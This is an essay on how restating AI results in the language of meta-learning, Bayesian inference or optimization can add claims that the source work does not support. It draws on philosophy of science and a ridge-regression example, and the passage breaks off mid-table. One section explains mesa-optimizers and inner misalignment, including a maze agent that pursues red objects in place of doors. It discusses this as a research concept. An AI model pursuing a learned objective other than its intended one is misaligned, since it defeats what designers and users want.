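# When restating results across alignment frameworks clarifies and when it adds unstated claims

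## Three ways to describe a model that learns

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. Many arguments in the field start from a result in another area, such as a proof in Bayesian statistics or an experiment on meta-learning (training a system on many related tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one). The writer then restates the result in other terms, often those of optimization, and draws a conclusion about safety. Restating a result can make it much clearer, but it can also add a claim that the original work didn't support. A small experiment from 2016 shows how easily one observation can be described in several ways.

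Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a neural network to play two slot machines. Each machine paid out 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise. Both probabilities were drawn at random between 0 and 1 at the start of each episode and stayed fixed for its 100 pulls. The network's only inputs were its last choice, the payout from that choice and the number of the pull. After 20,000 training episodes, the researchers froze the network's weights and ran 300 new episodes. The network still adapted to each new pair of machines as the payouts came in. It lost less to bad pulls than two well-known hand-designed strategies, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than a third, Gittins indices. These scores are averages over the best five of 100 training configurations, so they show what such a network can do, not what it usually does. When the researchers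 removed the payout from the input, the network's play fell to chance.

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) reports much the same result with five machines. The network averaged 0.67 per pull in games of 10 pulls, 0.79 in games of 100 and 0.80 in games of 500. Random pulling averages 0.50, and a player who knew the best machine from the start would average about 0.83, so the network had little left to gain in the longer games.

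To explain how a network can improve after training ends, we first need to describe training. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means choosing a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing, and then changing the weights to reduce the loss. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly computes which small change to each weight would lower the loss and makes that change. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) compares training to fitting a line or a cubic curve through data points, which is about right at the conceptual level.

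The slot machines require a variant called reinforcement learning, because no one supplies the right answer. The system acts and receives a reward, and training adjusts the weights so that the system earns more reward on average. A player also has to balance exploration (pulling a machine to find out how good it is) against exploitation (pulling the one that looks best so far).

Both 2016 networks were recurrent, which means that internal activity from each step feeds into the next. This activity can still change when the weights are frozen. Whatever the network picks up about the machines in front of it during a test episode must therefore be in this activity, which is its response to the context, meaning the inputs it has received so far.

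### As meta-learning

Wang and colleagues describe what happened as one learning procedure producing another. An outer loop runs across episodes and changes the weights by gradient descent, while an inner loop runs within a single episode and changes only the activity. Duan and colleagues call them "slow" and "fast" reinforcement learning. In the more formal description in Hoppmann and Scholz's *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a probability distribution generates tasks, and the outer loop searches for the shared knowledge that gives the lowest average loss after a little adaptation to each task. In systems like these two, the division is implicit because the programmers write only the outer loop. The inner loop is a name for what the trained network does with its context.

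Researchers usually use "in-context learning" to mean that a language model gets better at a task from examples in its input, with its weights unchanged. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest defining it more broadly, as any case in which context lowers the loss on later predictions in a non-trivial way. By this definition, working out which noun a pronoun refers to is a simple form of in-context learning.

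Describing the model this way raises the questions of how well the learned procedure works and where it stops working. Wang and colleagues then trained networks on pairs of machines whose payout probabilities always summed to one, so pulling either machine gave information about both, and tested them on easier and harder pairs. They also stress that the inner procedure can differ from the outer one "in arbitrary ways". On its own, that phrase means only that the inner procedure may explore differently or update at a different rate, though a cautious engineer might find it worrying.

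### As Bayesian inference

A statistician could describe the same play without mentioning learning procedures at all. Give each machine a set of hypotheses, one for every possible payout probability $\theta$, and a prior, the probability assigned to each hypothesis before any pull. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after the data $x$:

$$P(\theta \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{P(x)}$$

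The forecast for the next pull, called the posterior predictive, is the average of all the hypotheses' forecasts, each weighted by that hypothesis's posterior probability. If every payout probability is equally likely at the start, then after $w$ wins and $l$ losses the forecast chance of a win is $(w+1)/(w+l+2)$. For example, after two wins and one loss it is 3/5.

Why should a trained network have anything to do with this? Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, give a short argument for the case of pure prediction. Suppose the network assigns probability $\pi(\tau)$ to a whole sequence $\tau$ and pays the log loss, $-\log \pi(\tau)$. Each training sequence arises in two steps: a draw of a hypothesis $\theta$ from the prior, then a draw of a sequence from that hypothesis. The expected loss is therefore

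$$-\sum_\theta P(\theta) \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \theta) \log \pi(\tau) \;=\; -\sum_\tau P(\tau) \log \pi(\tau), \qquad P(\tau) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(\tau \mid \theta).$$

The right-hand side is the cross-entropy between $P$ and $\pi$, which is minimized when $\pi = P$. The step-by-step forecasts of $P$ are exactly the posterior predictive, so a network that minimizes this loss forecasts as a Bayesian would, with the training distribution as its prior. This assumes that the network can represent $P$, that training reaches the minimum, and that the true source of the data is among the hypotheses.

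A Bayes-optimal player of the machines has to forecast payouts and also weigh the next payout against what a pull would reveal. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared trained networks with optimal strategies on ten prediction tasks and four two-machine gambling tasks, all simple enough for the optimal strategy to be computable. The networks behaved almost exactly as the optimal strategies would.

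This description naturally leads a reader to ask which prior training instilled and what happens when a machine doesn't fit it, for example because its odds change halfway through an episode. A bad forecast can do harm, but a posterior predictive contains no goals, so a reader who has only this description would have no particular reason to ask what the network wants.

### As optimization

The network's choices tend toward higher reward, so it is tempting to call it an optimizer. This is the vocabulary in which the danger question comes up. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Three of their terms come up constantly in what follows:

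- The base optimizer is the training process that adjusts the weights, usually some form of gradient descent.
- A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself carries out optimization toward some objective.
- Inner alignment is the problem of making that model's objective match the one it was trained on.

The alignment problem also includes what Hubinger and colleagues call outer alignment, which means choosing a training objective that captures what the designers want. Inner alignment can fail even when that choice is perfect. Their toy example is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. During training, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In an environment with blue doors and red objects, the agent may competently head for the red objects instead of the doors.

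Once we call the slot-machine network an optimizer in this sense, we can ask what it is optimizing for. In training, the number on its reward input always matched the payout the experimenters cared about, so a network that sought either one would have earned the same score. This is harmless with a two-armed slot machine, and in 2019 Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. They were worried about later systems, capable enough to do real damage while pursuing the wrong objective.

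It is easy to switch from one vocabulary to another. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a survey of how neural networks combine known parts into new wholes, labels the outer loop "base" and the inner loop "mesa-optimization" in passing, citing Hubinger and colleagues. But a mesa-optimizer must search internally against an objective, while an inner loop only has to adapt to context. In 2020, a similar slot-machine experiment started a dispute among alignment researchers about equating the two.

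### Behavior and mechanism

Much of the trouble comes from confusing two kinds of claim. Behavioral claims describe which outputs a system gives for which inputs, while mechanistic claims describe the internal process that produces those outputs. "The network plays about as well as a Bayes-optimal player" is a behavioral claim. "The network is an optimizer" is a mechanistic claim as Hubinger and colleagues define the word. They give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but is not an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything.

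Identical behavior can come from different mechanisms. Suppose one forecaster of coin flips stores only the number of heads and the number of tails. It is in the same internal state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads. A second forecaster stores the order of the flips and computes the counts each time it makes a prediction, so its state differs between the two sequences. With a uniform prior, both forecasters give a 3/5 probability of heads on the next flip after either sequence, and their predictions also match after any other sequence. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that their trained networks resemble the second forecaster, since nothing in training rewards a network for discarding the order.

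This applies beyond coin flips. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proved that every recurrent network has a feed-forward twin (a network without loops) whose outputs follow the same probabilities at any chosen delay after the input. An experiment that only sets the input and reads the output at that delay gives no evidence about which twin is running, however long it goes on. Looking inside the network can distinguish them quickly. In one worked example, recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

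Internal differences between two systems matter for safety when the systems agree only on the inputs tried so far. If they agree on every input they will ever receive, those differences don't affect what they do. Hubinger said in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that a model with an internal objective and a model with a bundle of heuristics can look identical in training and then generalize very differently. A mechanistic claim, if true, helps predict how a model will behave on new inputs. That is why people want to make such claims, and why it matters whether the claims are supported by evidence.

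Careful authors slide from one sort to the other too. Ortega and colleagues write that meta-learned systems behave "as if" they had a probabilistic model, which is behavioral. In the same introduction they write that these systems implicitly perform Bayesian updates "under the hood", which sounds mechanistic. Their argument from the log loss supports the first wording directly. It constrains the outputs of a network at the minimum and leaves the inside open. (Cognitive scientists have a similar distinction, between weak equivalence, where two systems compute the same function, and strong equivalence, where they also compute it in the same way, as Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) recount in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*.)

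Behavioral tests can still count against a mechanistic claim, even where they could never establish it. Language models with frozen weights often do better over repeated attempts when the input contains their earlier attempts and the rewards these earned, which researchers call in-context reinforcement learning. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) kept the attempts the same and changed the rewards. If the improvement depended on reward, labeling good attempts as bad should have ruined it, but it hardly changed when they flipped the rewards, replaced them with random values or deleted them. In a further test with a fixed set of earlier attempts, only 14 of 360 pairings of a model with a coding problem showed an improvement that depended on correct rewards. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' network played at chance without the reward input. The same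 phrase fits both systems because each improves with experience while its weights stay frozen, but the language models' improvement hardly depends on reward.

The measurements of the slot-machine network are a record of pulls and payouts under known conditions. Saying that the network has a learned algorithm, a stored prior or an internal goal adds a different claim to that record in each case. Any of these claims might be a good hypothesis. Philosophers of science have formal tests for whether two theories are equivalent, but people arguing about alignment seldom apply one before switching vocabulary. When someone takes a result from meta-learning, Bayesian inference or optimization and restates it in the terms of another, which claims come from the original result and which are new?

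## What philosophers of science require of a translation between theories

Philosophers of physics have long argued about when two theories are really one theory in different words. Nobody thinks the 1729 English translation of Newton's Latin *Principia* (1687) contains different physics. In the harder cases, which Weatherall surveys in *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (2018), the mathematics changes too. In 1788 Joseph-Louis Lagrange reformulated mechanics so that a physicist derives a system's motion from a single function related to its energy instead of adding up forces. Both methods give the same motions in standard cases, but whether Lagrange had a new theory or had only rewritten Newton's depends on what we think a rewriting has to preserve.

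### Matching predictions

Empirical equivalence is the least demanding standard. Two theories meet it if they apply to the same situations and make the same predictions about everything anyone could observe. Newton's theory of gravity and general relativity do not meet it. They make almost the same predictions for planets far from the sun, but their predictions for Mercury's orbit differ by enough to measure with a telescope.

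Nearly all philosophers agree that equivalent theories must make the same predictions. In the first two thirds of the twentieth century, some also held that this was enough, because they thought that a theory is only a tool for making predictions or that untestable assertions are meaningless.

Most philosophers now require more than matching predictions, because theories with the same predictions can describe very different worlds. Particles always have exact positions in Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory, but never in the textbook version. The two versions arguably predict the same result for every experiment, yet they have different laws, and only Bohmian mechanics is deterministic. The two coin-flip forecasters, whose predictions always matched, were a simpler example of this problem.

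Even a match in predictions can be hard to establish. In Bohmian mechanics every measurement is ultimately a measurement of position, so a proof of equivalence has to reinterpret all other measurements that way and make assumptions about which instruments are possible. In *Respecting Boundaries*, Wolf and Read (2023) point out that philosophers often compare only two theories' equations of motion, although conditions at the edge of a system also affect what an observer would see. They argue that a published proof of the equivalence of two familiar formulations of electromagnetism fails as presented because it leaves those conditions out, though they don't doubt the equivalence itself. On their view, judging equivalence requires first deciding what belongs to a theory's content.

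### Matching statements

A stricter test compares what the theories assert. Glymour (1970), in *Theoretical realism and theoretical equivalence*, and W. V. Quine, in a 1975 paper, held that equivalent theories must be intertranslatable, meaning that every assertion in one has a counterpart in the other and the translation preserves truth. Glymour made this precise with definitional equivalence, an existing idea from logic. Quine's version has serious flaws, and according to Weatherall it is equivalent to Glymour's once repaired.

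The construction starts from a theory in formal logic, which consists of a vocabulary and a set of axioms. An explicit definition introduces a new word $p$ by stating exactly when it applies, using only the old vocabulary:

$$\forall x\,\big(p(x) \leftrightarrow \varphi(x)\big)$$

Here $\varphi$ is a formula without any new words. If we add one such definition for each new word, we get a definitional extension of the theory. Take the theory of linear orders, such as numbers on a line, written with only the symbol $<$. We can define $x \le y$ to mean "$x < y$ or $x = y$". We could instead start from $\le$ and define $x < y$ to mean "$x \le y$ and $x \ne y$". Two theories are definitionally equivalent if we can extend each one with definitions of the other's vocabulary so that the extended theories have exactly the same consequences, as we can with these two versions of linear order.

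Barrett and Halvorson (2015), in *Morita Equivalence*, list three senses in which a definitional extension "says no more" than the original theory:

- Each structure that satisfies the old axioms grows into a structure for the new vocabulary in exactly one way.
- Any sentence in the old vocabulary that follows from the extended theory already followed from the old one.
- Every formula in the enlarged vocabulary has an equivalent in the old vocabulary.

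We can easily break these conditions by accident when we name something. Suppose we add the sentence "0 is the smallest element" to the theory of linear orders. This sentence implies that a smallest element exists, which is not true of every linear order, since the integers have none. It therefore adds a claim that can be stated in the old vocabulary, even though it looks like only a definition of "0". For this reason, logicians allow a definition of a name only if the old theory already proves that exactly one thing fits the description. Similarly, using "the network's objective" as a name for whatever a network is searching for assumes that it is searching for exactly one thing.

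Definitional equivalence cannot relate theories about different kinds of object, such as geometry written in terms of points and geometry written in terms of lines. Morita equivalence can, because it also allows definitions of new kinds of object. Categorical equivalence is looser still. It compares whole collections of models, along with the structure-preserving maps between them, and requires only that models correspond up to isomorphism.

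Glymour's best-known application compares two versions of Newton's theory of gravity. In the standard version, a gravitational field accelerates bodies, while in the geometrized version there is no such field and bodies follow the straightest available paths through a curved spacetime. The two versions agree on the masses and on every trajectory. Each standard model corresponds to exactly one geometrized model, but several standard models correspond to the same geometrized one. Because the translation back is not unique, Glymour concluded that the theories are not equivalent.

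Weatherall objects that the same argument would separate two formulations of electromagnetism that physicists use interchangeably. One uses fields and the other uses potentials, and many potentials correspond to a single field. If we treat all those potentials as descriptions of one situation, as physicists do, the two formulations are equivalent. To judge whether the two versions of gravity are equivalent, we likewise first have to decide whether the differences among the standard models that share a counterpart are real. A many-to-one translation therefore shows where we need to make such a decision.

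### Matching subject matter

Two theories can also match formally without being equivalent. The mathematics of Brownian motion describes both a grain of pollen jostled in a fluid and the price of a stock. Replacing "position" with "price" turns every statement about the pollen into a statement about the stock, but nobody would call these the same theory. The philosopher Lawrence Sklar made this point in 1982 with two one-sentence theories, "All lions have stripes" and "All tigers have stripes". They pass the formal tests because they have the same logical form, even though only one of them is true.

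Requiring matching predictions as well as a formal match excludes both examples, but Teitel (2021) argues in *What Theoretical Equivalence Could Not Be* that this isn't enough. Suppose that space is as Newton imagined it, with a real difference between rest and uniform motion. One person says that the center of mass of the universe is moving at 1 meter per second, and another says 2. The two claims contradict each other, even though they have the same form and no experiment could tell them apart.

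In 2014 Kevin Coffey argued more generally that no formal criterion can settle whether two theories are equivalent. He holds that they are equivalent when they have the same interpretation (interpretational equivalence), meaning roughly that they give the same account of what exists and how it behaves. Weatherall accepts part of this argument but replies that people who use formal criteria normally require empirical equivalence too, so they are not working with uninterpreted symbols. He adds that interpretations are hard to extract from a theory and can be worded in several ways, so we would still need some way to tell when two interpretations are the same.

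Teitel is stricter, arguing that if a formal match needs a further ingredient to show that two theories have the same content, then that ingredient is either dubious or almost enough to show it alone. That seems right to me as a warning about claims that two theories have the same content, but it has little bearing on claims that they don't.

 

Glymour needed the test only to show that two theories differ. A failed translation is good evidence that they do, but after a successful one we still have to check what the words refer to.

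### What an exact restatement is good for

Some philosophers come close to saying that a restatement with exactly the same content as the original is pointless. Kareem Khalifa defends explanationism, the position that a good account of how we know scientific explanations covers everything philosophically important about understanding why things happen. He has used it against several richer accounts of understanding. Stephen Grimm, for instance, describes understanding as an ability to predict how changing one variable would change another. Khalifa replies that people already use this ability when they compare explanations, so it adds nothing.

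Hunt (2020), in *Understanding & Equivalent Reformulations*, looks for cases where the understanding changes but the explanation stays the same. The main case is Lagrange's mechanics and William Rowan Hamilton's later version. Lagrange's version describes a system by its coordinates and their velocities and gives one second-order differential equation for each coordinate. Hamilton's replaces velocities with momenta and gives twice as many equations, all first-order. The two have the same physical content by categorical equivalence, the technical criterion Hunt favors.

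A planet of mass $m$ orbiting a star shows the difference. Let $r$ be its distance from the star, $\theta$ its angle around the orbit and $V(r)$ its potential energy. The two functions are

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}m\left(\dot r^2 + r^2\dot\theta^2\right) - V(r), \qquad H = \frac{p_r^2}{2m} + \frac{p_\theta^2}{2mr^2} + V(r).$$

The angle $\theta$ appears in neither the Lagrangian $L$ nor the Hamiltonian, so the angular momentum $p_\theta$ is constant. In Hamilton's version we can replace $p_\theta$ with a fixed number, which leaves a problem about $r$ alone. In Lagrange's version the angular velocity $\dot\theta$ remains, and it varies because the planet speeds up as it nears the star. Using the constant to eliminate $\dot\theta$ from $L$ before deriving the equation of motion gives the wrong equation for $r$.

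Hunt concludes that a restatement improves understanding when it changes what we need to know, or what is enough to know, to give an explanation. Writing "V" for "5" everywhere doesn't do this, so it is a trivial variant. An explanationist could answer that only our grasp of the concepts has changed, not our understanding of the planet. Hunt replies that we can only grasp an explanation through some set of concepts. An explanationist could also insist that one version is more fundamental and so explains better. But Khalifa's strategy relies on accepting many kinds of explanation, which makes it awkward to privilege one version.

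The dispute is partly about which benefits count as "understanding". But even someone who sides with Khalifa can see that a variable dropped out of the problem. Adding no new claim is not a flaw in a restatement.

### Reduction and bridge principles

Few restatements in alignment aim at full equivalence. More often they derive or explain a result from one vocabulary in another, which is closer to what philosophers call reduction. The standard starting point is Ernest Nagel's model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* sets out in detail. In Nagel's 1961 version, we reduce one science to another by showing that the laws of the first follow logically from the assumptions of the second.

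If the two sciences use different terms, logic alone is not enough to derive the laws of one from the other. The mechanics of molecules has no term for temperature, so deriving a law about temperature from it requires a further premise that uses terms from both sciences. Nagel called such premises "coordinating definitions", and philosophers now usually call them bridge principles. An example is the statement that the temperature of a gas is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules.

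Nagel thought that a bridge principle could be an account of what a word already means, a convention adopted by "deliberate fiat", or a factual hypothesis, which needs evidence like any other. We can't tell which it is from the wording. If we simply decide to use "temperature" for average kinetic energy, nobody can prove us wrong, but the law we derive is then about average kinetic energy, and we still have to find out whether thermometers track it. It is a mistake to call a link a convention when someone asks for evidence and then treat it as a fact when drawing conclusions.

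Nagel also required bridge principles to be well established and not chosen to suit the derivation. This matters because the model's logical conditions alone would let every theory "reduce" to an inconsistent one, since anything follows from contradictory premises.

Some critics of Nagel's model point out that scientists rarely begin with bridge principles. They notice that two theories resemble each other and infer the links afterwards. This is a fair description of how people find reductions, but the links still need to be justified once they are in use. Other critics, including Paul Feyerabend, argued that a new theory usually corrects the old one instead of implying it. In a later model by Clifford Hooker, we derive an analog of the old law and then argue that it is close enough to the original. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nagel had already asked for correction,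 and that later writers allowed for it through approximation. Machine-learning restatements often hold only approximately too, and in those cases the writer must also report the size of the error.

### A worked example: ridge regression

Ridge regression is a standard statistical method, and it has a well-known Bayesian restatement that is small enough to check by hand. Suppose we want to predict $y$ from $x$ by multiplying $x$ by a weight $w$, and we have a single data point, $x = 1$ and $y = 2$. A weight of 2 would fit it perfectly. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights, so that one data point doesn't pull the weight too far. It picks the $w$ that minimizes

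$$(y - wx)^2 + \lambda w^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$ this is $(2-w)^2 + w^2$. Its derivative is $4w - 4$, which is zero at $w = 1$. Nothing so far involves probability.

A Bayesian can get the same number from a different starting point. Assume that $y$ equals $wx$ plus random noise, and that the noise has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Assume also a Gaussian prior for $w$ with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to

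$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(y-wx)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{w^2}{2\tau^2}\right).$$

The posterior is highest where the exponent is closest to zero. Multiplying the exponent by $-2\sigma^2$ gives $(y-wx)^2 + (\sigma^2/\tau^2)\,w^2$, which is the ridge formula with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$, so the posterior peaks at the ridge weight. A Gaussian's peak is also its mean, so the posterior mean is the ridge weight for any data point.

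The variance of the posterior is $\sigma^2/(x^2 + \lambda)$, and here the match ends. A penalty of 1 means that the noise variance and the prior variance are equal. They could both be 1 or both be 4:

| Description | Weight | Posterior variance | Probability that the weight is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, penalty 1 | 1 | not defined | not defined |
| Bayesian, both variances 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 8% |
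| Bayesian, both variances 4 | 1 | 2 | 24% |

If $w$ measures a drug's effect and a negative value means harm, an 8% chance of harm and a 24% chance might lead to different decisions. The ridge calculation supports neither figure. The estimate is the same in both frameworks, but the uncertainty comes from assumptions that ridge regression doesn't require.

The relationship is many-to-one, as with the two versions of gravity. Each pair of variances determines one penalty, but infinitely many pairs give the same penalty. We can treat all pairs with the same ratio as one model if we care only about the estimate, but not if we care about the uncertainty.

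The data barely help to choose between the two Bayesian models. Before $y$ is measured, the model with both variances at 1 gives the value 2 a probability density of about 0.104, and the model with both at 4 gives it about 0.110. Measuring $y$ many times at $x = 1$ would be a better test, because the variance of the readings estimates $\sigma^2$ directly.

The restatement is still useful in Hunt's sense. Someone who knows that an instrument's noise variance is 4, and that weights in similar problems vary around zero with a variance of 1, can choose a sensible penalty of 4 without trial and error. But it doesn't follow that a program running ridge regression represents a prior or holds a degree of belief, since it may store only the penalty. The same caution applies to Bayesian descriptions of language models.

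### Quine's objection

All this relies on telling definitions apart from factual claims. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), Quine argued that no clear line separates statements that are true by meaning from statements that are true because of how the world is. He reasoned that we test our statements against experience together, not one at a time, so when a prediction fails, we can keep any single statement by changing others.

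The ridge example shows how this could happen. Suppose the repeated readings scatter far more than the assumed noise variance allows. An analyst could give up the assumption, blame a faulty instrument, or decide that "noise" was only ever meant to cover one source of error. If there is no firm answer to whether the statement about noise was a hypothesis or a definition, the boundary between restating a result and adding to it also looks unstable.

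I think Quine's point has to be granted as far as the labels go.

The status of a bridge principle can change over time, and philosophers still disagree about what kind of link Nagel's own principles express. But whether a conclusion follows from the stated premises doesn't depend on how we label them. A posterior variance of 0.5 follows if the premises include $\sigma^2 = 1$ but not if they include only $\lambda = 1$, whether we call $\sigma^2 = 1$ a definition, a convention or a fact. If the links also let us prove something new in the old vocabulary, as the sentence about a smallest element did, they are more than definitions relative to that theory, whatever we say about meaning in general.

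Quine held that even logic is open to revision in principle, but none of the disputes about alignment depends on revising it. A more practical difficulty is that most arguments in the field are informal, so a reader often has to reconstruct the links between claims, and two careful readers may reconstruct them differently.

Supporters of formal criteria could also appeal to holism and say that the theories about lions and tigers differ once we include everything people believe about the two animals, such as that nothing is both. Teitel answers that no existing equivalence proof covers a whole body of background belief, and doubts that anyone could write all those beliefs down. This limits the derivability check as well. We can check a conclusion against stated premises, but readers also bring unstated beliefs, and a change of vocabulary changes which ones they bring.

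### Analogies, borrowed equations and names

Sometimes a writer offers only a resemblance between theories, with no explicit links. Mary Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963) sorts the properties involved in such a comparison into three groups. When physicists compare gas molecules to billiard balls, the properties that carry over, such as motion and impact, form the positive analogy. Properties that clearly don't, such as color, form the negative analogy. Those nobody has checked yet form the neutral analogy, which Hesse valued most because it suggests new predictions to test. The danger is treating neutral properties as positive before anyone has tested them.

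Scientists also reuse equations across fields. In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), Paul Humphreys calls widely reused equations computational templates and stresses that they rest on the assumptions used to construct them. Those assumptions may hold in one field and fail in another, so each new use needs its own justification. Tarja Knuuttila and Andrea Loettgers use the term "model template" for a mathematical structure together with a general idea of the kind of phenomenon it fits. One of their examples is the use of models of magnetism to study neural networks.

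In the magnetic models, each atom points up or down and influences others. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield used similar mathematics for a network of neurons that are on or off, and showed that it settles into stable patterns that can serve as memories. The proof uses a quantity called "energy", which never increases as the neurons update one at a time. It also assumes that any two neurons influence each other equally. Pairs of atoms in a magnet ordinarily do, but connections in the brain are generally not symmetric. The theorem still holds for the mathematical network, but calling the quantity "energy" doesn't help establish whether the theorem applies to brains.

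Words can mislead even without any mathematics behind them. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that researchers gave parts of their programs "wishful mnemonics", names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott advised calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

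In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) extends the complaint to the names of tests. If researchers call a dataset a test of reading comprehension and a program outscores people on it, journalists report that computers read better than people, even though the program may have found statistical shortcuts that work only on that dataset. Mitchell argues that even if experts know such words are shorthand, the words mislead the public and can also shape how experts think about their own systems.

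McDermott's substitution is a useful test for alignment arguments if we apply it fairly. A defined technical term should pass, because its definition carries over to the new label. If we replace "mesa-optimizer" with "G0034" and keep the definition by Hubinger and colleagues, we can still ask whether anyone has found, in a given network, the internal search that the definition requires. We lose the impression that a system that adapts quickly must want something.

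### Source result, dictionary and added claim

The seven cases that follow sort each restatement into three parts. None of the philosophers above proposed this scheme. It is a working device that borrows from several of them:

- The source result is what someone proved or measured, in the vocabulary in which they first stated it.
- The dictionary is the set of definitions and assumptions that link the terms of the two vocabularies. It can contain explicit definitions as well as bridge principles of all Nagel's kinds.
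- An added claim is a conclusion that the new vocabulary suggests but that doesn't follow from the source result and the stated dictionary.

In the ridge example, the source result is that $w = 1$ minimizes the penalized error. The dictionary contains the Gaussian noise, the Gaussian prior and the equation $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. A posterior variance of 0.5 does not follow from these entries, so it is an added claim. If we add $\sigma^2 = 1$ to the dictionary, the variance follows, but the new entry is a factual hypothesis about measurement error that needs its own support. Checking a restatement therefore means checking both the derivation and the evidence for each factual entry in the dictionary.

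An added claim may be true, and it may be the most interesting part of the restatement, much like Hesse's neutral analogies. But the proof or experiment behind the source result is not evidence for it, so whoever makes the claim has to say so and find a test, such as taking more readings at $x = 1$.

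## In-context learning restated as Bayesian inference

Researchers often describe in-context learning as Bayesian inference. The best support is a log-loss theorem by Ortega and colleagues about forecasters trained on a known distribution of tasks. Nobody can write down the distribution of tasks behind internet text, so extending the theorem to large language models requires further assumptions.

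### The log-loss theorem

As before, $P(\tau)$ is the probability of a training sequence averaged over the hypotheses $\theta$, and $\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that the network assigns to it. To see why matching $P$ gives the lowest expected log loss, split the loss into two parts:

$$-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log \pi(\tau) \;=\; -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) \;+\; \sum_\tau P(\tau)\log\frac{P(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)}$$

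The first part doesn't depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far $\pi$ is from $P$. It is never negative, and is zero only if $\pi$ and $P$ agree on every sequence that can occur. So $P$ is the only best forecaster, and the divergence is exactly how much worse a network does by differing from it.

To see that $P$ forecasts as a Bayesian would, write its forecast for the next item as a ratio:

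$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{P(x_{\le t})}{P(x_{<t})} = \sum_\theta \frac{P(\theta)\,P(x_{<t}\mid\theta)}{P(x_{<t})}\,P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t})$$

The fraction in the middle is Bayes' rule, and the result is the posterior predictive. The derivation doesn't assume that the network uses Bayes' rule.

The Bayesian vocabulary also gives us a guarantee that is hard to see in terms of losses and weights. Since $P(\tau)$ is at least $P(\theta)P(\tau\mid\theta)$ for any hypothesis $\theta$, the total log loss of $P$ is at most $-\log P(\theta)$ more than that of a forecaster who knew from the start that $\theta$ was right. With eight equally likely hypotheses, the difference is at most three bits, however long the sequence.

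The theorem is weakest for sequences that are rare or absent in training, which is where safety researchers would most like to use it. The divergence weights each sequence by how often it occurs in training, so bad forecasts on rare sequences barely increase it, and bad forecasts on sequences that never occur don't increase it at all. Ortega and colleagues note, for instance, that accuracy on sequences longer than those in training depends on how well the network generalizes.

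### A coin and a table of counts

Suppose a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and we see three heads in three tosses. The posterior density is $4\theta^3$, and the forecast for the next toss is

$$\int_0^1 \theta\cdot 4\theta^3\,d\theta = \frac{4}{5}.$$

A program could get the same number from a table with one entry for each pair of heads and tails counts, which takes 55 entries for a ten-toss game. The entry for "three heads, no tails" is 0.8. The table has no list of possible biases, no prior and no updating step, yet its log loss is as low as any other predictor's.

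As with ridge regression, the claim that "the network represents a posterior over the coin's bias" is an addition. It might be true of a particular network, but an output of 4/5 is not evidence for it.

Mikulik and colleagues examined the inside of their trained networks by fitting a small extra network to translate internal states between a trained network and the Bayesian forecaster. They then checked whether the translated states led to the same outputs. Translation worked very well from the trained network to the Bayesian forecaster but was often inaccurate in the other direction, as we would expect if the trained network keeps details that the Bayesian forecaster discards. By their definition, two machines are computationally equivalent only if the translation works both ways, so "implement" in the title of their paper is a little strong.

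As a control, they also tested untrained networks with random weights, which often scored about as well as trained ones on the comparison of internal states, though not on outputs. A large random network tends to end up in a different state after each history, so its state already contains the counts in some form. Finding the counts in a trained network therefore doesn't show that training put them there or that the network uses them.

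### Which prior does a network have?

The theorem identifies the network's prior with the training distribution at the minimum of the loss, but real training can stop elsewhere. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies this in transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. In one setting, each task is an urn with a fixed mix of colored balls, and the network sees a series of draws. The researchers drew a limited number of urns from a broad distribution and trained the network only on those.

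Two Bayesian forecasters are relevant. The memorizing one has a prior over just the urns in training, and the generalizing one has a prior over every possible mix. With coins instead of urns, we can compute how they differ. Let the training set contain only two coins, equally common, with probabilities of heads of about 0.21 and 0.79 (exactly $\tfrac12 \pm 1/\sqrt{12}$):

| Heads in a row so far | Forecast if every bias is equally likely | Forecast if only the two coins exist |
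|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
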